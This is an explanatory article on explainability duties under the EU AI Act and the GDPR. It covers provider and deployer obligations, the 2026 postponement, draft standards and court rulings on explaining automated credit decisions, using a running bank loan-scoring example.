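# Explainability requirements in AI regulation and whether they change development practice

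## What do explainability, interpretability and transparency mean in AI regulation?

Explainability requirements are legal rules that make organisations give reasons for the outputs of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or build those systems so that other people can understand them. Lawmakers aim them mainly at uses where an output can lead to someone losing or being denied a job, benefit or loan. The best-known are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. As Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

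Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a machine-learning model, a program trained on past loans to predict who will repay, gave the application a low score. At least four people may ask why, and no single answer will suit all of them.

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what went wrong and what to do about it. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of telling Person A that the bank refused the loan because A's credit score was similar to Person B's. An engineer can use that explanation, but an applicant can do almost nothing with it. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, is more useful. For example, the bank would have approved the mortgage had the applicant's average debt been 15% lower. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements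 paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest this form for laypeople.

Past cases help the loan officer decide whether to follow the score. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a software toolkit that includes ProtoDash, an algorithm that finds earlier customers whose profiles resemble the applicant's and whose repayment records match the model's prediction. The officer can then judge whether the comparison is reasonable.

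A validator checks the model independently of the team that built it and has little interest in this particular applicant. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding and does not cover generative AI, describes this job for American banks. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its outputs with what later happened. When checking a model's underlying theory is impractical, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.

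Finally, the regulator wants grounds for holding the bank to account. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors may demand explanations that show compliance, often with rigorous documentation.

A fifth audience is the model's own developers. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports on a bank that used AI alongside its older lending rules and considered developers the most important audience for explanations. The bank said that explaining the model to customers was technically possible but would require a thorough understanding of which narratives different groups of consumers could follow. A bank can therefore use explanation tools daily without showing the results to any applicant it refuses.

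These audiences also have conflicting interests, which Nannini maps for the AI Act in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024). Companies that make or use AI tend to prefer opacity, which protects their trade secrets. People affected by a decision want to know enough to contest it, but too much detail can make it hard for them to see what matters. Oversight bodies want to protect those people's rights without stifling the industry.

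### Four words that regulators use differently

Regulators have not agreed on a definition of explainability, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several. US agencies define it in engineering terms, as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles focus on the person affected, who should be able to understand how the system arrived at the outcome. There is even more confusion about interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led to it, and they note that the US standards agency NIST reverses the two.

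Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a particular audience the reasons for an AI system's output, in a form that audience can use. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) similarly treats explanations in law as answers to explicit or implicit questions, given to help the intended audience understand. The paper adds that these answers need not be tailored to each individual, since the law often addresses an "average" customer. Explainability is also a matter of degree. A supervisor may well conclude that a model is explainable to a certain extent, and how much is enough depends on the use.

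Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or what its output means. The AI Act mostly refers to interpreting outputs. A loan officer can do this by knowing what a score of 57 implies, even without knowing how the model computed it.

Transparency means disclosing information about a system, its data, its limits and its use. It doesn't necessarily include explanations of individual outputs. For example, a lender could publish a long document about its scoring model without telling a rejected applicant why they were refused.

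Trustworthiness is a wider judgement that also covers safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. Explanations can help people judge whether a model is trustworthy, but they don't make it trustworthy. Sovrano and colleagues show this in their discussion of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. If a model discriminates against a group and the explanation correctly shows this, the explanation is faithful and the model is explainable, but nobody should trust it with loan decisions.

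### One decision or the whole model

An explanation can cover a single output (a local explanation) or the general behaviour of a model (a global explanation), and the two can identify different causes. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that income may carry half of the total weight in a model while credit history decides a particular case.

For example, suppose a bank's scorecard awards up to 50 points for income, 30 for credit history and 20 for time in the current job, with a pass mark of 75. An applicant scores 45 for income, 0 for credit history and 12 for the job, and the bank refuses the total of 57. Globally, income matters most. But full marks for both income and job would have raised this applicant's score only to 70, still a refusal, while 18 points for credit history would have been enough to pass. A letter naming income as the main factor in the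 bank's lending would describe the model correctly but would be useless, even misleading, to the applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that developers, validators and regulators care more about the global explanation, while customers care more about the local one.

Anyone with the scorecard can do that arithmetic. A scorecard, like a small decision tree, is an inherently interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to read directly. Many modern models, such as deep neural networks, combine their inputs through thousands of parameters or more, in ways that nobody can reduce to a readable rule, so people call them black boxes. To explain a black box's output, developers use post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method after the model is trained. The most common type, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to an output.

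The difference matters legally because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, whereas the scorecard is its own explanation and so cannot be. People may also struggle to understand post-hoc explanations. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites experiments in which people shown the output of several post-hoc methods were unsure how to interpret it.

### From an ethical principle to narrower duties

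Explainability entered EU policy as part of a campaign for trust, as Langenbucher describes in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*. The European Commission's 2018 strategy on AI called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, a major step for building trust. In 2019, a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the Commission introduced the phrase "trustworthy AI" in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

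The guidelines contained seven non-binding principles: human control of AI systems, accountability, safety and robustness, proper handling of data, fair treatment of people, benefit to society and the environment, and transparency. Explainability comes under transparency rather than being a separate principle. In Recital 27 of the AI Act, which summarises the guidelines, transparency includes "appropriate traceability and explainability", as well as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and informing them of their rights.

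Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, guide its interpretation but are not binding. Recital 7 says the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account, but the Act narrows the principle. Recital 72 refers to designing high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can understand how they work, but it leaves out the applicant.

Nannini's history of the drafts shows that the right to explanation for affected people was added late and after some resistance. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no article on it. A European Parliament committee suggested one in September 2022, the member states' common position that November did not include it, and Parliament put it into its negotiating position in 2023. It remained in the final deal and is now Article 86. The EU ended up with a few specific duties (technical documentation, instructions for use,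 and for some decisions an explanation to the person affected) and no general requirement to build explainable AI.

Article 3 of the Act defines the roles that determine who has which duty. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. If a software company sells the scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both.

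The Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those in regulated products covered by Annex I. None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mondaq reports. For AI in regulated products, the start date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

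A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems. Large language models are the usual example. Authorities can already enforce the duties of model providers, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

Nannini complains that the Act does not specify what makes an explanation sufficient. Much of what the requirements mean in practice will come from harmonised standards, European technical standards that give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance with the law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one reason for the postponement is to give policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines.

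### What would count as a change in practice

Developers can respond to such duties with a little work or a great deal. The levels below run from the weakest change to the strongest, with the lender as the example.

| Change | At the lender | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Developers know the rule exists and roughly what it asks | Surveys and interviews |
| Added documents | The team writes model descriptions or instructions it did not write before; the model stays as it was | Internal files, published documentation |
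| Better explanations | Refused applicants receive reasons that are more accurate or more useful | Tests of the explanations against the model, and with the people who receive them |
| Different choice of model | The team replaces a black box with a model it can read, or restricts what the black box may decide | Design records, inventories of models in use |
| Shift in staff, budget or release decisions | The bank hires validators, funds explanation work, or holds back a model that nobody can explain | Budgets, job records, delayed or cancelled releases |

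Nannini cites Panigutti and colleagues, who studied AI-based exam monitoring and found that documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures could meet the Act's transparency and oversight requirements without an explanation method or an inherently interpretable model. If that holds more widely, a lender could satisfy much of the law by adding documents.

A stronger change is not always better for the applicant. Replacing a black box with a simpler model may reduce accuracy, though researchers dispute how often it does. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators may have to accept some complex models with limited explainability, provided the models perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards.

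### Why timing does not prove cause

A change in development practice that follows a law may have other causes. Banks, for example, had reasons to want understandable models long before the AI Act. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned in 2001 that a black box that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in a credit-rating process. American supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find explainability implicit in the documentation and validation that this type of guidance requires. Banks also have a financial motive, since a bank that does not know how its model works cannot tell when the model is about to lose it money. If a European lender replaces a neural network with a scorecard in 2027, the AI Act will be one of several possible causes.

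*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* describes a bank whose AI system marked mortgage applications with traffic-light colours for office staff. The model was interpretable enough that explaining it posed no challenge beyond those of earlier systems. That was in 2021, the year of the Commission's first draft of the Act, so a researcher who first visited the bank in 2028 could easily mistake the model's interpretability for an effect of the Act.

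A before-and-after comparison around December 2027 could also miss some of the Act's effects. Firms have been able to read drafts since April 2021, so some may have adjusted years before any duty applied. A lender that looks unchanged may have decided against buying an opaque model because of the law.

Comparing teams gives stronger evidence that regulation changed practice than timing alone. A company might have a credit-scoring team, whose product is high-risk, and an advertising team, whose product usually is not. If explanation work grows in credit scoring once the duties apply but stays flat in advertising, a general trend toward explainable AI is a less likely cause. However, credit teams also answer to banking supervisors, so a new supervisory letter in the same year would make the cause unclear.

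Loosening a rule can reveal as much about its effect on practice as tightening it. In April 2026 the US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance and said that failing to follow the new text will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. If American banks keep testing and documenting their models as thoroughly as before, habit and self-interest probably explain much of that work.

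## What must providers and users of high-risk AI explain under the EU AI Act?

One of the European Commission's reasons for regulating high-risk AI, according to its *AI Act* page, was that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or a public benefit. For high-risk systems, the Act mostly requires the provider to give information to the deployer and the regulator, rather than to explain every decision. The person affected has a separate right to an explanation under Article 86.

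Suppose a software company sells a bank the credit-scoring model from the loan example. The company, as provider, must write a technical file for the authorities and instructions for the bank. The bank, as deployer, must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of the model and report problems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of these duties. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties but changed little of their content.

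### What the regulator can read

Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, and how the provider tested the system. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs.

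For the credit model, the file might record that the developers tried a scorecard, found that a neural network predicted defaults better, and added a tool that lists the main factors behind each score. A regulator could ask whether the better predictions justified using a model that is harder to understand. But Article 11 does not prohibit the company from choosing the neural network, as long as it documents the choice.

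This file is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems. Article 11 gives the bank no right to see it. The provider must keep the file available for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies may supply the contents of Annex IV in simplified form, using a template that the Commission must produce. The July 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size. How much these companies write about their design choices will depend on what the template includes.

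Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and the bank can notice risks and monitor performance. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the database that the system searched and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring. A log entry giving the application number, the model version and a score of 57 may be enough, even though it doesn't explain the score. If the bank has kept the applicant's data and that version of the model, an analyst can run the case again to look for the reason. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

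### What the bank can read

Article 13(1) is the Act's main rule on interpretability. Providers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the outputs and use them properly. Because this duty concerns design, a provider can't meet it by adding documentation to a system whose outputs deployers can't interpret.

Under the next sentence of Article 13, the type and degree of transparency that are sufficient depend on the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. For the bank, those are mainly the duties in Article 26 to follow the instructions, oversee the system and monitor it. The duty to explain a decision to the applicant comes from Article 86, in a different chapter. On a literal reading, a system can therefore be transparent enough for Article 13 without giving the bank what it needs to answer a refused applicant.

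The rest of Article 13 deals with the instructions for use. They must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the foreseeable risks and the measures for human oversight. Under Article 13(3), they must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output" and include information that helps deployers interpret the output, but in both cases only "where applicable".

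A provider whose model has no explanation feature could argue that the first item doesn't apply, because there is no capability to describe. A regulator could reply that Article 13(1) required the model to have an explanation feature. Similar qualifiers appear throughout Articles 13 and 14, and the provider is the first to decide what they mean for its system.

| Provision | Qualifying words | What the provider must judge |
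|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1), design | "sufficiently transparent" | How much the bank needs to understand |
| Article 13(3), explanation features | "where applicable" | Whether there is any such feature to describe |
| Article 13(3), performance for particular groups | "when appropriate" | Whether to report accuracy separately for, say, younger applicants |
| Article 14(3), built-in oversight measures | "when technically feasible" | Whether it can build a safeguard into the product |
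| Article 14(4), what overseers must be able to do | "as appropriate and proportionate" | How far each ability must go for this use |

The bank also needs accuracy figures to interpret a score. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numerical threshold. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions. Some metrics are more informative than others. If 95 of every 100 borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters. The default rate at each score is more useful. If 4 of every 100 past borrowers with a score of 80 defaulted, a loan officer can estimate that a similar applicant with that score has about a 4% chance of defaulting.

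Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the data these systems later learn from. For example, if a credit model learns only from the loans it approved, its data will never include the refused applicants who would have repaid.

### The people who oversee the system

Article 14 requires providers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", and the Act gives existing interpretation tools as one example of what to consider.

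Article 14(4) also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For example, a loan officer who has seen the model get 200 applications right may not check the 201st. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. This is a modest remedy, since an officer who knows about the bias can still approve whatever the model recommends. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

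Article 26 sets out the bank's duties. The bank must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters as much as understanding, because an officer who sees that a score is wrong but needs three managers' signatures to override it will probably override few scores. If the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must alert the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system.

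Deployers also have to tell people when they use a high-risk system. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using one at work. A bank that uses one to make or help make decisions about applicants must tell them so, but Article 26 doesn't require the bank to give reasons.

Banks can meet some of these duties through rules they already follow. If a bank complies with EU financial law on internal governance, the Act treats the general duty to monitor the system as fulfilled. For a bank that builds its own model, complying with those rules also covers most of the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. Some of the Act's duties may therefore create no new work for banks.

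A bank can also become a provider without building a model. Under Article 25, it does so if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts a general tool to a high-risk purpose, such as by turning a chatbot into a system that scores loan applicants. The original company must then provide documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that overlooked such a clause could have to give the regulator a technical file on a system whose inner workings it had no right to see.

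### Does the Act require an explanation method?

There are two ways to read these articles, and a provider's costs could depend heavily on which one regulators adopt.

On the demanding reading, a black box needs some method for explaining its outputs. Article 13 requires providers to design systems so that deployers can interpret the outputs, and to describe in the instructions the technical measures that help them do so. Annex IV requires providers to assess which of these measures are needed, and Article 14 refers to interpretation tools. These repeated references would be odd if providers could always do without such tools and measures.

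On the lighter reading, good documentation and trained staff can be enough. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those that are "available". It also allows a provider to rely entirely on oversight measures that the deployer carries out. Articles 11 to 15 don't name feature attribution, counterfactual explanations or any other method, and they don't ban black boxes. Panigutti and colleagues studied exam monitoring and found that documentation and organisational measures could meet the requirements, which supports this reading for at least one use.

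The lighter reading fits the wording better, but whether documents are enough depends on what the overseer has to do. If the loan officer only needs to know how far to trust the scores in general, the instructions can cover this by giving the default rate at each score and warning that the model performs worse for people with a short credit history.

Catching individual errors is harder. Suppose a clerk enters a monthly income of €4,000 as €400, and the model gives the applicant a low score. The instructions will not reveal the mistake. An accurate explanation naming income as the main reason for the low score would show the officer where to look. The bank could instead have staff check every input in every refused application, but this would take much more time.

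Under Article 14(4), overseers must be able to reject an output "in any particular situation". Providing only documentation is therefore hard to defend where staff are supposed to correct individual decisions. Staff can follow a scorecard's arithmetic, but for a neural network with 300 inputs, the provider would probably need to supply an explanation tool, have staff check cases independently, or limit what the model may decide. Regulators cannot use enforcement to settle whether documentation alone is enough until the duties apply.

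### Who checks compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For nearly all Annex III uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this itself. It reviews its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, and adds the CE mark.

Biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems whose assessment can involve an outside body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Annex I products, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in their own product legislation. That procedure often involves an outside body, but if the legislation lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer keeps that option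 when it adds high-risk AI to the product.

Some providers can avoid the high-risk duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though Annex III lists its use, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring does.

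Normally, nobody outside the company will decide whether a credit model is "sufficiently transparent" before a bank starts using it. National market surveillance authorities can examine the model afterwards. For banks, the authority will usually be the financial supervisor. These authorities can demand the technical file and logs, and Article 74 gives them access to training data and, as a last resort, source code. They can also require the company to correct the model or withdraw it from the market.

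Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main provider and deployer duties. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for an inadequately transparent system and €20 million for a misleading technical file. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

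A fine for insufficient transparency is harder to justify than one for a missing document. An authority can easily prove that a provider has no technical file. But if the provider of a credit-scoring system has written 200 pages of documentation and trained a bank's staff, the authority must show that a loan officer still can't interpret the score, and the Act includes no test for that.

### The standards and guidelines that should fill the gaps

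Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "sufficiently" into criteria an engineer can check. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and several other areas. Once they finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the standard gives a provider the presumption of compliance only after that reference is published.

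The harmonised standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the publication of the first standard, EN 18286, in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. This standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its compliance work, but doesn't settle what a loan officer should be able to understand.

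The draft standards closest to explainability are the three parts of prEN 18229:

- **Logging (part 1).** This draft entered enquiry, the stage at which national members and others can comment, on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists a due date of 12 February 2025, more than 15 months earlier.
- **Transparency (part 2).** StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes this draft as a set of concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. It was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The Parliament's briefing gives the same status for October.
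- **Human oversight (part 3).** The enquiry on this draft ran until 7 October 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has clauses on testing for automation bias, on helping designated people interpret outputs, and on training material for them.

The oversight draft appears to go further than Article 14 on automation bias, since it includes testing for the bias and the Act mentions only awareness of it. The draft's clause on interpretation is about a page long and treats interpretation partly as a matter of training. This gives some support to the lighter reading of the Act, but a table of contents is weak evidence of how strict the requirements are.

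Criticism of these drafts may not change the first editions. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up AI standards. If an enquiry is positive, they can skip the usual formal vote, publish the standard and deal with the comments in the next version. DIN also charges at least €105.20 for the oversight draft, which limits access to a document that could help determine how millions of people's applications are handled. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

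International standards on explainability are further along but carry less legal weight. In 2025, the standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability, and ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the kinds of information that make up transparency. Their guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still in development in July 2026. A provider can use the published documents to plan its work, but following them doesn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

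The Commission could also help by issuing the guidelines Article 96 requires on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which contain all the system requirements discussed here. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address the earlier question of which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus, adopted in July, still listed guidance among the delayed aids to compliance. It also requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers of Annex I products can fit the Act's duties into their existing risk and quality management. Those should reduce duplicate paperwork, but they won't necessarily specify how much transparency is enough.

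### The postponement and its critics

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. The current main dates are below, and the last two come from the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules start to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
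| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of certain large EU IT systems must comply |

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements the Act depends on, and that keeping the original date risked significantly higher costs. A provider that guessed in 2026 what "sufficiently transparent" meant might have had to redo its work when the standard appeared, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same model differently. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased with the extra time, although they still had to start telling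 customers about chatbots in August.

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objects to the delay. Its article *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) argues that the Commission made no proper impact assessment and listened disproportionately to industry. EDRi says the EU should have supported the existing rules with guidance, resources and enforcement. It argues that the EU instead taught powerful companies that they can wait until a rule is about to apply, call it too difficult and get it changed. EDRi also criticises the Omnibus for moving machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into sectoral rules.

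The missing standards justify some delay, but they are a weaker reason to postpone all the duties. Harmonised standards were never a legal precondition, and Article 17 provides for companies that comply by other means. A provider doesn't need a European standard to record a model's design choices, keep logs or tell a bank how often its predictions are wrong. The EU could have started with those duties and postponed the ones that depend on unclear wording. The standards may still not be ready by the fixed dates, so companies could make the same argument again in 2027.

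Even after the duties start, many existing systems will be exempt. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the cut-off date. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2030. The Omnibus clarifies that if one unit was lawfully sold before the cut-off date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches an opaque hiring tool shortly before December 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new employers for years without meeting Articles 11 to 15.

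This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, including those that would make a system easier to understand. The strength of that incentive will depend on what counts as a significant change. Lenders, for example, regularly retrain credit models on recent data. If authorities treat routine retraining as a change of design, most credit models will lose the exemption fairly soon. If they don't, a bank could keep retraining the same type of black box for a decade with no duty to make it more transparent.

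## What explanation is a person owed after an automated decision in the EU?

People in the EU can demand an explanation of an automated decision under two main laws. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers decisions that a computer makes alone or very largely determines. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human had a real say, but only for certain high-risk systems, and people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. A GDPR judgment about a €10-a-month phone contract is the source of most of what lawyers know about what makes an explanation adequate.

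### What Article 86 covers

The Act gives the right to "any affected person" but does not define the phrase. It plainly includes a rejected loan applicant and may also include companies. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, counts companies among those who could find the right useful.

The applicant must ask the deployer, the company using the AI system, so they write to the bank rather than the company that built the model. This works well if the bank runs the model itself. If a credit agency runs it and sells the bank only a score, the agency is the one clearly using the system, but the bank still makes the decision. Article 86 covers decisions "taken by the deployer", so on a literal reading it applies to neither company.

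The decision must also meet three conditions, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The deployer must have based it on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A patient whose doctor relied on AI in a medical device usually falls outside the right, because medical devices come under Annex I. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as being refused a job, loan or benefit normally does. The person must also "consider" that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the applicant's own view counts, a bank can't reject a request for an explanation just because it thinks refusing the loan did no harm.

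A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption for systems without significant risk also exempts its system from Article 86. AlgoSoc worries that companies will overuse this exemption, and an applicant would be unlikely to notice.

If the right applies, the deployer owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant who scored 57: "Our model gave you 57 points, and we require 75. A loan officer reviewed the score and agreed with it." This describes the model's role, but the applicant could argue that it leaves out the main elements of the decision. The score practically was the decision, on this argument, so its main elements must be whatever produced it, in this case a credit history worth 0 points out of 30. The bank could argue that the score was itself the main element, but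 the applicant's argument is better, because the letter gives the applicant nothing to check or dispute.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, interprets Article 86 even more broadly. It calls for companies to disclose the system's purpose, the specific data they used, and how those data led to the outcome.

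The right to an explanation in Article 86 has two exceptions. EU or national law can restrict the right, for instance for some police decisions, as long as the restriction complies with EU law. The right also applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides it.

### When a human signs the decision

The GDPR is the most important of those other laws. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The duty falls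 on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

Companies could use the word "solely" to avoid the requirement. A bank could have a loan officer approve each of the model's refusals and then argue that a human had decided.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed that route in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant their score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions.

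The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the agency's client "draws strongly on" it (quoted in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a later case). Otherwise the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation of how it calculated the score, and the lender generally doesn't know.

AlgoSoc takes the judgment to mean that Article 22 now covers some partly automated decisions, where the automated part plays a determining role. The Court set no percentage for how often people must follow the automated result before its role counts as determining. A bank will struggle to show that its officers decide independently if they refuse 99 of every 100 applicants who score below the pass mark, but it has a good case if they approve 30 of them after reading their files. Many combinations of human and machine will still fall outside the GDPR right, such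 as AlgoSoc's example of a public body whose algorithm selects people as possible fraudsters for officials to investigate.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds most when an official reviews a system's output before deciding. It requires only that the deployer took the decision "on the basis of" the output, so even a careful review doesn't remove the right to an explanation.

### The €10 phone contract

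The case that defined a GDPR explanation began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, as the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) recounts. It refused CK even though her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

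CK took the dispute to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least adequate reasons why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this ruling didn't know what the company had to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

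The Court started with the word "meaningful", which the GDPR's language versions express differently, and treated the different meanings as complementary. BEUC summarises the result as information that is functional, important, relevant and intelligible. The Court then looked at the GDPR's other rules on information, which require plain language and a concise, accessible form. It gave the most weight to the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. People can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so the Court found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h). This ended a long scholarly dispute about whether the GDPR contained one.

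The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. The word "actually" is important because a general leaflet on how credit scoring works would not have told CK why she failed the check despite a good score. The operator might have set an unusually high threshold, or someone might have made a mistake, and only an account of her own case could show which.

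The Court also ruled that a company can't just send a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

For the applicant with 57 points, a letter like this would probably be adequate: "We used your income, credit history and time in your current job. You scored 45, 0 and 12 points, and we require 75 in total. With 18 more points for credit history, we would have approved the loan." The bank would also need to say why the credit-history score was zero, such as two missed payments, so that the applicant could check whether the record was right.

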